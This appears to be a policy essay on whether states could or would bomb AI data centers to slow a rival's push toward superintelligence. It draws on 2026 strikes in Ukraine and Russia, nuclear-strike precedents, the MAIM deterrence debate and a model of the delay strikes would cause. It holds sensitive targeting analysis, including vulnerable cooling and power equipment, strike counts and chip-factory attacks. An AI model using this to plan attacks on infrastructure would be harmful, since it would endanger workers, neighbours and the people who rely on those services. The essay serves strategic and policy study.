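On 23 September a Russian strike destroyed the Kyiv data center of MiroHost, a Ukrainian web-hosting company, while its staff were sheltering elsewhere. The strike affected only about one customer in 20 because MiroHost had reserved capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia (Stokel-Walker, *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, the Ukrainian version of an article for Scientific American).

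In October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centers belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex, first at Sasovo, then Kaluga, then Vladimir (DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia*). The Kaluga center is in an industrial park and was designed to be Yandex's largest, with 63 megawatts of power and more than 3,800 server racks. Yandex said that several of the center's modules were completely out of operation (Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*).

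The strikes disrupted email, payments, navigation and deliveries for thousands of businesses and households. Two of the three sites were still offline in mid-October, according to mitk.am's *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր Ռուսաստանի* (2026), an article in Armenian. Ukraine then struck a data center in the Saratov region belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. A senior manager said the strike had not affected operations, which is plausible if the building was still under construction, as Mint reports.

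Ukraine aimed to disrupt Russian military planning and communications. Russia had repeatedly attacked Ukraine's digital infrastructure, and a senior official told reporters that Ukrainians also wanted to show they could do the same to Russia.

None of these attacks was a preventive strike on AI development, so they are more useful as evidence of what a strike does to a data center and its users. The Yandex sites housed three supercomputers with Nvidia A100 processors, which Russia would struggle to replace, but the A100 dates from 2020 and the three machines together had only a few thousand. A large training cluster has more than 100,000 processors. Every attacker was already at war, so none had to decide whether hitting a data center was worth starting a war. The targets ranged from a building in Kyiv to one outside the small town of Sasovo, and nothing suggests that either side chose them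 for their isolation.

### Staff, neighbors and defenses

| | Reactor that has run | Enrichment plant | AI data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on site | Operators and scientists | Technicians | Usually tens to a few hundred, but thousands during construction |
| Hazardous release | Fission products, dangerous far downwind | Toxic gas and uranium dust, dangerous nearby | Smoke from fuel, batteries and plastics, dangerous nearby |
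| Concealment | Difficult, though Syria managed it for years | Possible in tunnels or ordinary halls | Difficult for the building, easier for the work inside |
| Usual protection | Air defenses | Air defenses, sometimes depth | Fences, guards and cameras |

A strike on a finished data center would probably kill few people, especially at night. But AI companies often expand a campus while part of it is already running, so thousands of construction workers could be there during a strike. Striking early to stop a project might therefore kill more people than waiting. At Osirak and Al Kibar, by contrast, the attacker had reason to strike early, because waiting would have made the reactor more dangerous to bomb.

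The worst chemical hazard is probably a fire. By a rough calculation, backup generators supplying 63 megawatts, Kaluga's capacity, would burn about 400,000 liters of diesel a day, and operators usually store at least a day's supply. Burning diesel and batteries would pollute the air around the site but would not force a city 50 kilometers away to evacuate.

Building far from cities therefore does less to protect people from a conventional attack on a data center than from an attack on a running reactor. Most of the benefit comes from the first few kilometers, which protect neighbors from smoke and from weapons that miss. Tens of kilometers would matter much more against a nuclear weapon, the danger Cold War planners had in mind. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure among China's most extreme options. It also lists a nuclear explosion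 high in the atmosphere. The electromagnetic pulse could wreck electronics across much of the United States, and no site in the country would be remote enough to avoid the danger.

Large data centers are hard to hide. Almost all the electricity they use ends up as heat, so a one-gigawatt campus gives off about 40 times as much heat as the reactor at Al Kibar was designed to produce. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this heat and the size of the buildings make data centers difficult to put underground. Data centers are also fragile, because damage to the cooling or power equipment can shut one down even if the servers survive. An attacker could therefore aim at transformers and chillers, where few people work.

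Most industry security standards are about keeping intruders out. Connor Martin, of the Council on Foreign Relations, told Stokel-Walker that stopping drones or missiles is a very different problem. Operators can put screens around generators and ventilation units, and use radar, cameras and radio sensors to detect drones. But aviation law generally forbids them to jam or shoot down a drone without official permission, and some newer drones send no control signals that radio sensors could detect.

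Many more governments could attack a data center than could attack Fordow, where Israel needed an American bomb weighing 13.6 tonnes. The Shahed drones that disabled Amazon's buildings carry warheads of roughly 50 kilograms. Their limited range makes a campus in Texas much safer from them than one in Abu Dhabi. The protection comes from distance from Iran, so a site in the middle of Houston would have it too.

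### Harm to people who depend on the servers

Moving a data center to the desert protects the people who would have lived beside it, but not the users who reach it over a network. If a bank relies on a single site and that site is damaged, a customer in Dubai loses access whether the servers are across the street or 300 kilometers away. A remote location could also prolong the outage if spare parts and repair crews have farther to travel.

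People can do without most of the services reported lost in 2026 for a few days. But hospitals and ambulance dispatchers also use cloud computing, and a long outage there could kill people. To use invented numbers, if a strike interrupted services used by 20 million people and raised each person's risk of death by one in a million, 20 people would die. In the earlier example, moving a data center away from a city cut *h*, the number of civilians killed by the strike itself, to 10, so the outage would kill twice as many.

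Backups protect these people more than distance does. MiroHost lost its building but kept most of its customers online from three other countries, while some of Amazon's customers lost data stored nowhere else. A hospital's records can fit on servers almost anywhere, but a service that needs tens of thousands of AI chips can move only if somebody has that many to spare.

Striking a data center used only to train models would harm few outside users. Delaney suggests that policymakers who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence site data centers away from critical civilian and military infrastructure. But distance is not enough to protect civilians if the same building holds hospital records and a training run. Companies have a commercial reason to combine training with other work, since the same chips can train a model and then serve customers. An attacker may also be unable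 to tell who would be affected. RUSI notes that the large cloud companies do not publish client lists or say where they host each client's work, which can move between regions.

Lawyers disagree about how much of this harm an attacker must consider. In a war, a data center is a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and damaging it would bring a definite military advantage. Just Security explains that, in the American and Israeli view, a building that meets this test is a military target as a whole, so the loss of civilian servers inside it does not count against the attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross would count that loss. On either view, the attacker must consider any deaths the outage would cause. Joseph Jarnecki, a RUSI analyst, told reporters that the strikes on Russian data centers probably broke international humanitarian law.

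A preventive strike on an AI project would have trouble meeting the legal test. The target's contribution to military action must be more than speculative, and a model still in training contributes nothing yet. Planned military use can be enough, but the attacker would need good evidence of the plan. Outside a war, the attacker would first have to justify using force at all.

### Whether AI has an equivalent of fuel loading

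A reactor becomes much more dangerous to bomb once it has been loaded with fuel and run. A strike on a data center would release about the same smoke before a training run as after it, so the attacker would not have to strike by a certain date to avoid contaminating a city.

There might still be a deadline after which a strike would no longer work. The usual candidate is the start of fully automated AI research, when AI systems would design their successors with little human involvement. Hendrycks and Khoja call this an intelligence recursion and think it could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. They also think people would be especially likely to lose control of AI during it. Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that once a state reached superintelligence, it would be able to prevent an attack. A rival that believed this would feel pressure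 to act early, as Begin did in 1981, but it would fear for itself rather than for civilians near the target.

A rival would also find it hard to know when the deadline had arrived. Even fuel loading was hard to detect. American officials did not know whether Osirak was running when Israel bombed it, and in 1963 a spy plane looked for heat from a suspected reactor in China. Heat would not show what a data center was being used for, because chips give off about the same amount whether they are doing AI research or answering customers' questions. A rival would need informants at the company or access to its network. Hendrycks and Khoja think a rival could get these, since security at most AI companies is "remarkably lax".

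David Abecassis objects in *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) that automated research may not have a starting date. AI already speeds up the work of AI researchers, and he expects the gain to increase smoothly. A government could let its companies advance in small steps, none of which would justify an attack. Developers often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can add abilities after training by giving it better tools. Hendrycks has replied that thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research would be recognizable and would probably need months to produce superintelligence.

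Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Outsiders could monitor both more easily than what the chips are doing. He accepts that drawing the line there would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. It would also bring back a problem with the Begin Doctrine, because a government that bombed a half-built data center would be guessing how its owner meant to use it.

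### Whether states would dare to strike

RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr do not find the threat behind MAIM credible. As Mazarr summarizes their argument, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither would have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. If both governments adopted the doctrine anyway, the researchers fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also doubt that the threat would deter states from pursuing their projects. A state would lose its project whether it gave it up or was bombed, so it might as well try.

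Hendrycks and Khoja blame the risk of a mistaken attack on the race rather than on MAIM. They argue that even a state that kept going despite the threat would have to spend money on protecting its project, which would slow it down. It might also avoid automated research so as not to provoke an attack. They reject the RAND researchers' description of such threats as "unilateral and coercive", because they think those words describe the state seeking total dominance, while its rivals are defending themselves.

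The number of targets an attacker would have to hit depends on its goal. Interrupting one training run might take a single strike on a campus or its power supply. Preventing a country as large as China or the United States from resuming the work on other chips could well take hundreds of strikes. Israel had to hit only one building at Al Kibar, but in Iran a twelve-day bombing campaign by two countries did not eliminate the enriched uranium.

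Mazarr also disputes that a moment for striking would come. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so that no single advance would give one country complete control. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States disperse, conceal and harden its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favor making the AI industry more resilient. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, would see a heavily hardened project as a sign of hostile intent, so under MAIM the hardening that Mazarr proposes to calm a crisis could start one.

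In their joint critique of MAIM, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney put more weight on the fear of nuclear war. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and a missile attack on an American data center would be a greater provocation. China's leaders might decide to risk American domination rather than launch one. Wildeford and Delaney add that MAIM requires governments to stop regarding training an AI model as ordinary business and bombing a data center as outrageous. They also doubt that either country will get far enough ahead to frighten the other into attacking, since China was only about six months behind when they wrote.

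Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a gap of a few months could widen quickly once research is automated. They add that attitudes can change, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. American generals have never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to trigger a nuclear response, yet no country has taken down the American power grid.

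That example supports Wildeford and Delaney at least as well. If anything, it suggests that fear of American nuclear weapons keeps rivals from attacking American infrastructure, which includes large data centers. For MAIM to restrain the United States, China would have to be willing to take a risk that, by Hendrycks and Khoja's own account, has deterred everyone so far.

In a later essay of his own, Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect that, he gives a 60 percent chance that its sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. The figures are guesses, and the sabotage he has in mind includes hacking, cutting cables and killing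 researchers. He considers missile strikes less likely than any of those, so his estimate for the bombing of a data center would be lower.

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. If a rival corrupts a training run, the developer can restart from the last good copy. In the war games Abecassis has observed, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. He argues that the threat of delay will not deter a government that believes its survival is at stake. To deter such a government, the attacker would have to threaten something other than the AI project, which is far more likely to lead to war.

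He also finds the case for inspections circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between the start of automated research and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. If acting then proved too late, inspections could help enforce an earlier red line. They suggest that a state can begin with espionage and minor sabotage, which would avoid part of the circularity because neither requires the rival's permission. They never claimed that MAIM would delay superintelligence forever. Abecassis acknowledges that his war games are a small sample, and the players had no real data centers to lose.

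### Owners with nuclear weapons

Iraq and Syria had no nuclear weapons when Israel bombed their reactors, but the United States and China, the most likely owners of an AI project that a rival would want to stop, both have them and could destroy an attacker's cities. Leaders have backed away from strikes when the threat of retaliation was much weaker. In 1994 North Korea was not known to have a bomb, but its artillery was enough to make an attack on its nuclear site at Yongbyon look extremely dangerous. In 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if Moscow bombed China's nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union never bombed them.

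Nuclear weapons do not deter every attack on the country that has them. Iraq fired missiles toward Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1991, and in 2026 Ukraine attacked data centers inside Russia, which has the world's largest nuclear arsenal. Neither Israel nor Russia responded with nuclear weapons. But both attacks came during wars already under way, and neither threatened the survival of the country attacked. A peacetime attack on a leading AI project could look much more serious to a nuclear-armed country, because it might believe its future power depended on the project.

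The choice of weapon could add to the danger. Delaney notes that China apparently has no long-range missile that Americans could recognize as non-nuclear if it were fired at the United States. American leaders would have about half an hour to decide whether an incoming missile was nuclear. He expects remote siting to reduce the risk of escalation, partly because fewer people would die. However, some thinly populated areas of the United States contain nuclear missile silos. Cheyenne, Wyoming, has data centers and is next to an air force base that controls some of those silos, so a missile heading there could look like the start of a nuclear war. To lower *w*, the deaths from whatever a strike sets off, an AI company would have to build away from such bases as well as from cities.

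An attacker could avoid using missiles. Delaney suggests that China might secretly hire criminals to damage a data center or its connection to the power grid. The United States might then not know whom to blame, or might prefer not to say. Israel's silence after Al Kibar worked because Assad also had something to hide. An American company whose data center caught fire would face questions from customers, investors and reporters, although it might be able to keep a corrupted training run quiet.

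American companies have also put some of their computing in countries without nuclear weapons. Iran could not easily have attacked a data center in Virginia, but it hit two in the UAE on the second day of the war. Nobody knows whether the United States would respond to a peacetime strike on the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi as it would to one in Texas, and a rival might bet that it would not.

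## How long a strike would delay AI development

A bomb on a data center can destroy the building, the power supply, the cooling equipment and the chips. According to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), chips and other computing equipment make up the large majority of a data center's capital cost. PitchBook's *Iran war raises new risks for AI datacenters* (2026) puts average construction costs at about $10.7 million per megawatt in 2025, so a one-gigawatt campus would cost roughly $10.7 billion, excluding chips and servers.

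Much of what an AI developer needs is outside the data center that a strike would hit. A trained model is a file of numbers. A model with a trillion of them takes up roughly 2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and its owner can keep copies in several cities. The researchers and the people who write the algorithms usually work far from the data center. The factories that make the most advanced chips are mostly in Taiwan and would keep delivering new ones unless someone attacked them too. An interrupted training run can restart from the last saved copy if the developer stored it in another building.

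If an attacker hit only the transformers and chillers, the owner could not use the chips until it repaired the site or moved them elsewhere.

### A simple estimate

Suppose a country's installed compute, *S*, doubles every *T* months. A strike destroys a fraction *f* of it, and new chips keep arriving on the old schedule. After *t* months the country has *S* × 2^(*t*/*T*) − *fS*, which is what it would have had anyway minus what it lost. To reach some level *M*, it needs *T* × log₂((*M* + *fS*)/*S*) months. Without the strike it would have needed *T* × log₂(*M*/*S*). The difference is the delay:

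Delay = *T* × log₂(1 + *fS*/*M*)

If compute doubles every 12 months and a strike destroys 90 percent of it, the country needs 11.1 months to return to its previous level (*M* = *S*). A project that needs four times the pre-strike compute (*M* = 4*S*) is delayed by only 3.5 months, because the destroyed chips would have been a smaller share of the total by then. A single strike cannot delay any target at or above the pre-strike level by more than one doubling time, because in that time the country installs as much compute as it had before the strike.

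The same reasoning covers heavier attacks. The table assumes a doubling time of 12 months throughout.

| Attack | Delay if *M* = *S* | Delay if *M* = 4*S* |
|---|---|---|
| One strike destroys 50 percent | 7.0 months | 2.0 months |
| One strike destroys 90 percent | 11.1 months | 3.5 months |
| One strike destroys 90 percent, and deliveries stop for a year before resuming where they left off | 23.1 months | 15.5 months |
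| One strike destroys 90 percent, and later strikes destroy 90 percent of every new delivery | 39.9 months | 39.9 months |

In the last row, the country always has one-tenth of the compute it would otherwise have had, so it must wait for a tenfold increase, or 3.3 doublings.

These numbers are an illustration, and they rest on several assumptions:

- Compute grows at a steady rate, and the strike does not change that rate except where the table says so.
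- The strike ruins the chips, so repairing the power supply would not bring them back.
- Progress depends on how much compute the country has installed at a given moment, although a real training run uses its chips for months.
- The country devotes the same share of its compute to AI research after the strike as before.
- Algorithms do not improve.

### A more detailed model

One researcher has published a fuller model of attacks on AI compute, with runnable code. The model starts from a target, such as enough computation to train a superintelligence or an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers. It measures the target in effective compute, which accounts for better algorithms as well as more chips, so an algorithm that gets the same result from half the computation doubles effective compute.

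The model takes its baseline for the growth of computing hardware from a forecast by Romeo Dean. It uses data from the research group Epoch AI on how that hardware is spread across countries and sites. Data on China are sparse, so the researcher uses separate estimates that give it about 14 percent of the world's AI compute, and assumes that tighter American restrictions reduce this share to 9 percent by the time of the strike. Another model, from the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, converts compute into algorithmic progress. The strike model then removes compute from the timeline and calculates how much later the country reaches the target.

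| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centers only | 50 to 90 percent of the defender's compute, once | Very little delay |
| Minimal, chip industry only | The factories that make and package advanced chips | Longest delay nearly ten times as great, but the effect fades as AI advances |
| Medium | Data centers and chip industry together | A similar longest delay, but the attack stays effective until later |
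| Maximal | Both, then 90 percent of new compute each month | The greatest delay |

The researcher roughly estimates that extensive attacks would delay AI development by one to five years. For attacks in the last year before superintelligence, the delay was three years or less in every scenario. This second estimate matters more for MAIM, under which states are expected to strike when a rival seems close to superintelligence.

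An attacker would need to hit many sites to cause even that delay. The researcher thinks a few dozen sites hold most of a country's AI compute, and fewer than about ten factories make or package the most advanced chips. Attacking both would involve several dozen targets by a conservative estimate, and destroying a single campus might take separate strikes on its halls and grid connections. China would have more targets to hit than the United States would, and its armed forces are less able to strike across an ocean. The model calculates delay from the percentage of compute destroyed, so the target count is a separate and rougher estimate.

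The Modern War Institute expects the construction of "digital megacampuses" to create high-value targets, which would reduce the number of strikes needed. But nearly 3,000 new data centers were under construction or planned in the United States in late 2025, according to Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026). Many of them will never train a large model, but some could house chips meant for a destroyed campus.

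There are few other estimates to compare with these. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, listed the time needed to build a data center or reach a given level of AI ability among about 400 open research questions. Delaney's 60 percent chance of a delay of at least six months covers every kind of sabotage, not only bombing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives no figure but similarly argues that attacks and threats could hold back the most advanced systems for a while, and that a permanent halt is implausible.

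### Whether the chips would keep coming

Both calculations depend heavily on the assumption that compute keeps growing. A Hoover Institution (2026) working paper lists constraints that could slow this growth, including the number of frontier chip factories and lithography machines, the supply of electricity, and whether investors can provide up to $9 trillion in five years. It also puts the number of elite engineers and data scientists in the hundreds and says that the supply of skilled laborers who can build data centers is limited too.

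If such limits stretched the doubling time to 24 months, losing 90 percent of compute would set a country back 22.2 months instead of 11.1. A country can absorb a strike easily only while it is building very fast. Rebuilding would also compete with planned construction for the same electricians and transformers, so that construction might fall behind schedule just when the country most needed it. Experts told Axios that American national security agencies have little slack to replace lost data center capacity, particularly in wartime.

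Investors may also pull back. Pure Data Centre Group, a London company with more than a gigawatt of capacity in operation or development, paused all its Middle East investments after an attack damaged one of its sites. "No one's going to run into a burning building, so to speak," its chief executive told CNBC, in a report reposted as *Drone Strikes on Data Centers Spook Big Tech, Halting Middle East Projects* (2026). Pure could invest in Europe or Asia instead, but an American developer attacked at home might have nowhere safer to go. The strike model's author expects private investment to disappear after an attack and assumes that the government replaces it. After a rival bombed its AI industry, a government might well provide the money, but it would still need to find builders willing to take on the work.

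An attacker could cut off the supply of AI chips by bombing the factories that make them. One researcher estimates that destroying the leading factories would remove more than 90 percent of future compute for years. Most of the important factories are in Taiwan, so a Chinese strike would hit a third party as well as the American supply chain. It would also cut off the Nvidia chips that Chinese developers import or smuggle.

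Factory strikes also work best early, when a rival still needs chips that have not been made. By the time there is clear evidence of dangerously capable AI, the rival may already have installed most of the chips it needs. Waiting for that evidence gives a government a stronger case for striking but reduces the delay a strike can cause, as with the nuclear strikes that Fuhrmann and Kreps studied.

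### Whether algorithms would make up the loss

Better algorithms let a developer do more with the chips that survive. If algorithmic efficiency also doubles every 12 months, regardless of what happens to the chips, the country recovers its former level of effective compute in about 7.5 months instead of 11.1.

But algorithmic progress may depend on compute. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and AI systems that do research also need chips to run. If AI systems were doing most of the research, destroying 90 percent of compute would leave far fewer of them running and lengthen the delay. *Against racing to AGI* says that improvements in algorithms and hardware "do not depend on accumulations of big compute clusters in specific locations". That is true of ideas already discovered and of small experiments that can run anywhere, but less clearly true of methods whose benefits appear only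 at large scale.

The strike model assumes that research speed depends on compute, with diminishing returns. Losing the first half of a country's compute slows research much less than losing nearly all of what remains, so repeated strikes are much more effective than one. The model's three-year limit on the delay in the final year comes from assuming an intelligence explosion, in which algorithms improve so fast that destroyed hardware soon matters little. That limit is less reliable if AI research speeds up more gradually. The delay could then be longer, but a rival would also have more time to act before superintelligence.

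### Concentrating the surviving chips

The defender could also concentrate its remaining compute on a single research effort. AI companies spend many of their chips answering customers' questions, and several pursue similar research at once. After a strike, a government could seize the surviving chips and give them to its leading developer. In the strike model, that developer receives nine-tenths of the surviving compute and of everything built later, and uses all of it for research.

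Suppose, using an invented number, that the leading developer owns 20 percent of the country's compute. The model assumes that such a developer uses 37 percent of its chips to serve customers, which leaves 63 percent for research, or 12.6 percent of the national total. A strike then destroys 90 percent of all compute evenly, and the leading project gets nine-tenths of what survives. It now has 9 percent of the old national total, or about 70 percent of the research compute it had before. If the strike destroyed only 80 percent, the project would have 18 percent of the old total, which is more research compute than it had before the strike.

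The researcher finds that centralizing compute in one developer offsets nearly all of the delay from the medium strike. After a lighter attack on the chip industry, centralization can leave the leading developer with more compute than it would otherwise have had, making the attack "involuntary industrial policy". For instance, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan might frighten the US government into giving one American company everyone else's chips.

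A model that centralizes nine-tenths of the surviving chips in the month of the attack is probably too favorable to the defender. The attacker would aim first at the leading project's largest campus, so that project would lose a larger share of its chips than others would. The surviving chips would be scattered among smaller sites and come from different generations, making them hard to combine for a large training run, which needs many chips exchanging data at high speed. Seizing them would also take them away from hospitals, banks and the armed forces. Centralization would still be possible, but the model leaves out most of these obstacles.

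A second difficulty is that the country might have centralized its compute without a strike. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* expects China to do so, in clusters of 100,000 or more processors, so that at least one Chinese developer can nearly match the American ones. A country that has already centralized cannot recover from an attack by centralizing. If a country would have centralized a year after the strike anyway, its leading project benefits from the earlier change for only a year. The offset should therefore be greatest for a country like the United States, whose compute is spread among competing companies.

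Iraq expanded its weapons program after the bombing of Osirak, and an American president could similarly respond to a strike by centralizing AI chips in a single project. Iraq had to build an enrichment industry almost from nothing, whereas a president could move existing, working chips from one company to another in weeks or months. Centralization should therefore produce results much sooner than Iraq's mobilization did, but it would also reach its limit sooner, because once a single project has all the chips there are no more to reassign.

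### The will to continue

All the model's estimates assume that the defender keeps racing to develop AI. A government might instead decide that its AI project had become too dangerous and open negotiations, in which case the delay would last as long as the agreement. Or it might conclude, as Saddam told Jafar he had, that the attack proved the need for a deterrent. The nuclear cases are not enough to predict how a much stronger country would react, since it would have more means to rebuild but also more to lose in a war.

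The researcher adds that the time an attacker gained might be of poor quality. A state that lost its lead to bombing would probably move its project into hardened sites under military control and work on abilities that could defeat the next attack. Safety research could suffer if staff expected another attack at any time. Two years of delay under a treaty could therefore have very different effects from two years of delay after a bombing, even though they would count as equal in the model.

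### Surviving models and surviving experts

A developer whose data center burned down would still have its trained models, just as Iran still has technicians who can run centrifuges. Models are harder to destroy than human expertise because they can be copied. Israel killed Iranian scientists whose expertise could not be copied, but an attacker trying to destroy a model stored in five cities would have to find all five copies. Copying also lets a developer use the same expertise in many places at once.

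Experts can do some work without equipment, such as designing a centrifuge on paper, but a model does nothing until somebody runs it on chips. Running one copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did. A high-end AI chip has around 200 gigabytes of memory, so about ten of them could hold the trillion-number model described earlier. A strike that destroyed 100,000 chips could therefore stop a developer from training a larger model but leave it enough chips to use its latest one for weapons design, hacking or further AI research.

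The delay from a strike would depend on how far the project had progressed. Before a dangerous model exists, any unfinished copies that survive may be worth little. Once training is complete, an attacker might gain very little by bombing the training site. This would resemble bombing an enrichment plant after its owner had removed the enriched uranium, except that the owner can duplicate the model for almost nothing.

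### Whether data centers can go underground

Hendrycks and Khoja think burying a large data center would be difficult and could alarm rivals. It is less obvious whether it would be too expensive.

Small underground data centers already exist. *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) mentions one, Pionen in Stockholm, and calls such places a specialized and expensive niche. In Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, Larry Hall, who owns the Kansas bunker company Survival Condo, says hardened underground construction in the United States costs more than $2,000 per square foot, twice as much as building above ground. A concrete shelter the size of an average data center might cost $200 million before energy and cooling.

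Hall sells bunkers, so he has a reason to understate the extra cost of building underground. If his figure is right, that cost would not rule out burial, because the building is a small part of a campus's total cost. If construction made up a quarter of the total and going underground doubled the construction cost, the total would rise by 25 percent. A government that thought its survival depended on AI could afford that increase.

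Time may be a greater obstacle than money to building data centers underground. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that a one-year delay costs a data center's owner more than a doubling of electricity prices would, and excavating halls for hundreds of thousands of chips could easily add a year or more. A country that put all its new data centers underground would then be certain to incur about as much delay as the simple formula gives for losing 90 percent of its compute in an attack that might never come. It could avoid most of that delay by continuing to build on the surface while it dug.

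The hardest part of burying a data center is removing the heat. A centrifuge plant like Fordow needs little power, but a one-gigawatt data center must draw a gigawatt of power and move the same amount of heat to the surface. By a rough calculation, removing that heat by evaporation alone would take about 36,000 tonnes of water a day. The cooling towers, transformers and power lines would have to stay exposed or connect to exposed equipment. American planners targeted two ventilation shafts at Fordow, and a buried data center would need far larger openings.

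Burying a data center would protect its chips but would not prevent a strike from delaying development. If an attacker wrecked the surface equipment and repairs took four months, the developer would lose about four months but keep the chips, its most expensive property. The attacker could strike again after the repairs, but it would then be waging a campaign against a country that could retaliate.

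How deep to dig depends on the enemy. Semafor's *Corporations dig deeper using bunkers to secure data* describes how Survival Condo builds 200 feet down with concrete walls nine feet thick, modeled on Cold War missile silos. The American GBU-57 bomb is said to penetrate to about that depth. A site in the Gulf threatened mainly by drones needs much less protection. A thick roof, separated halls and spare transformers might prevent most of the damage Amazon suffered, at a fraction of the cost and without years of tunneling.
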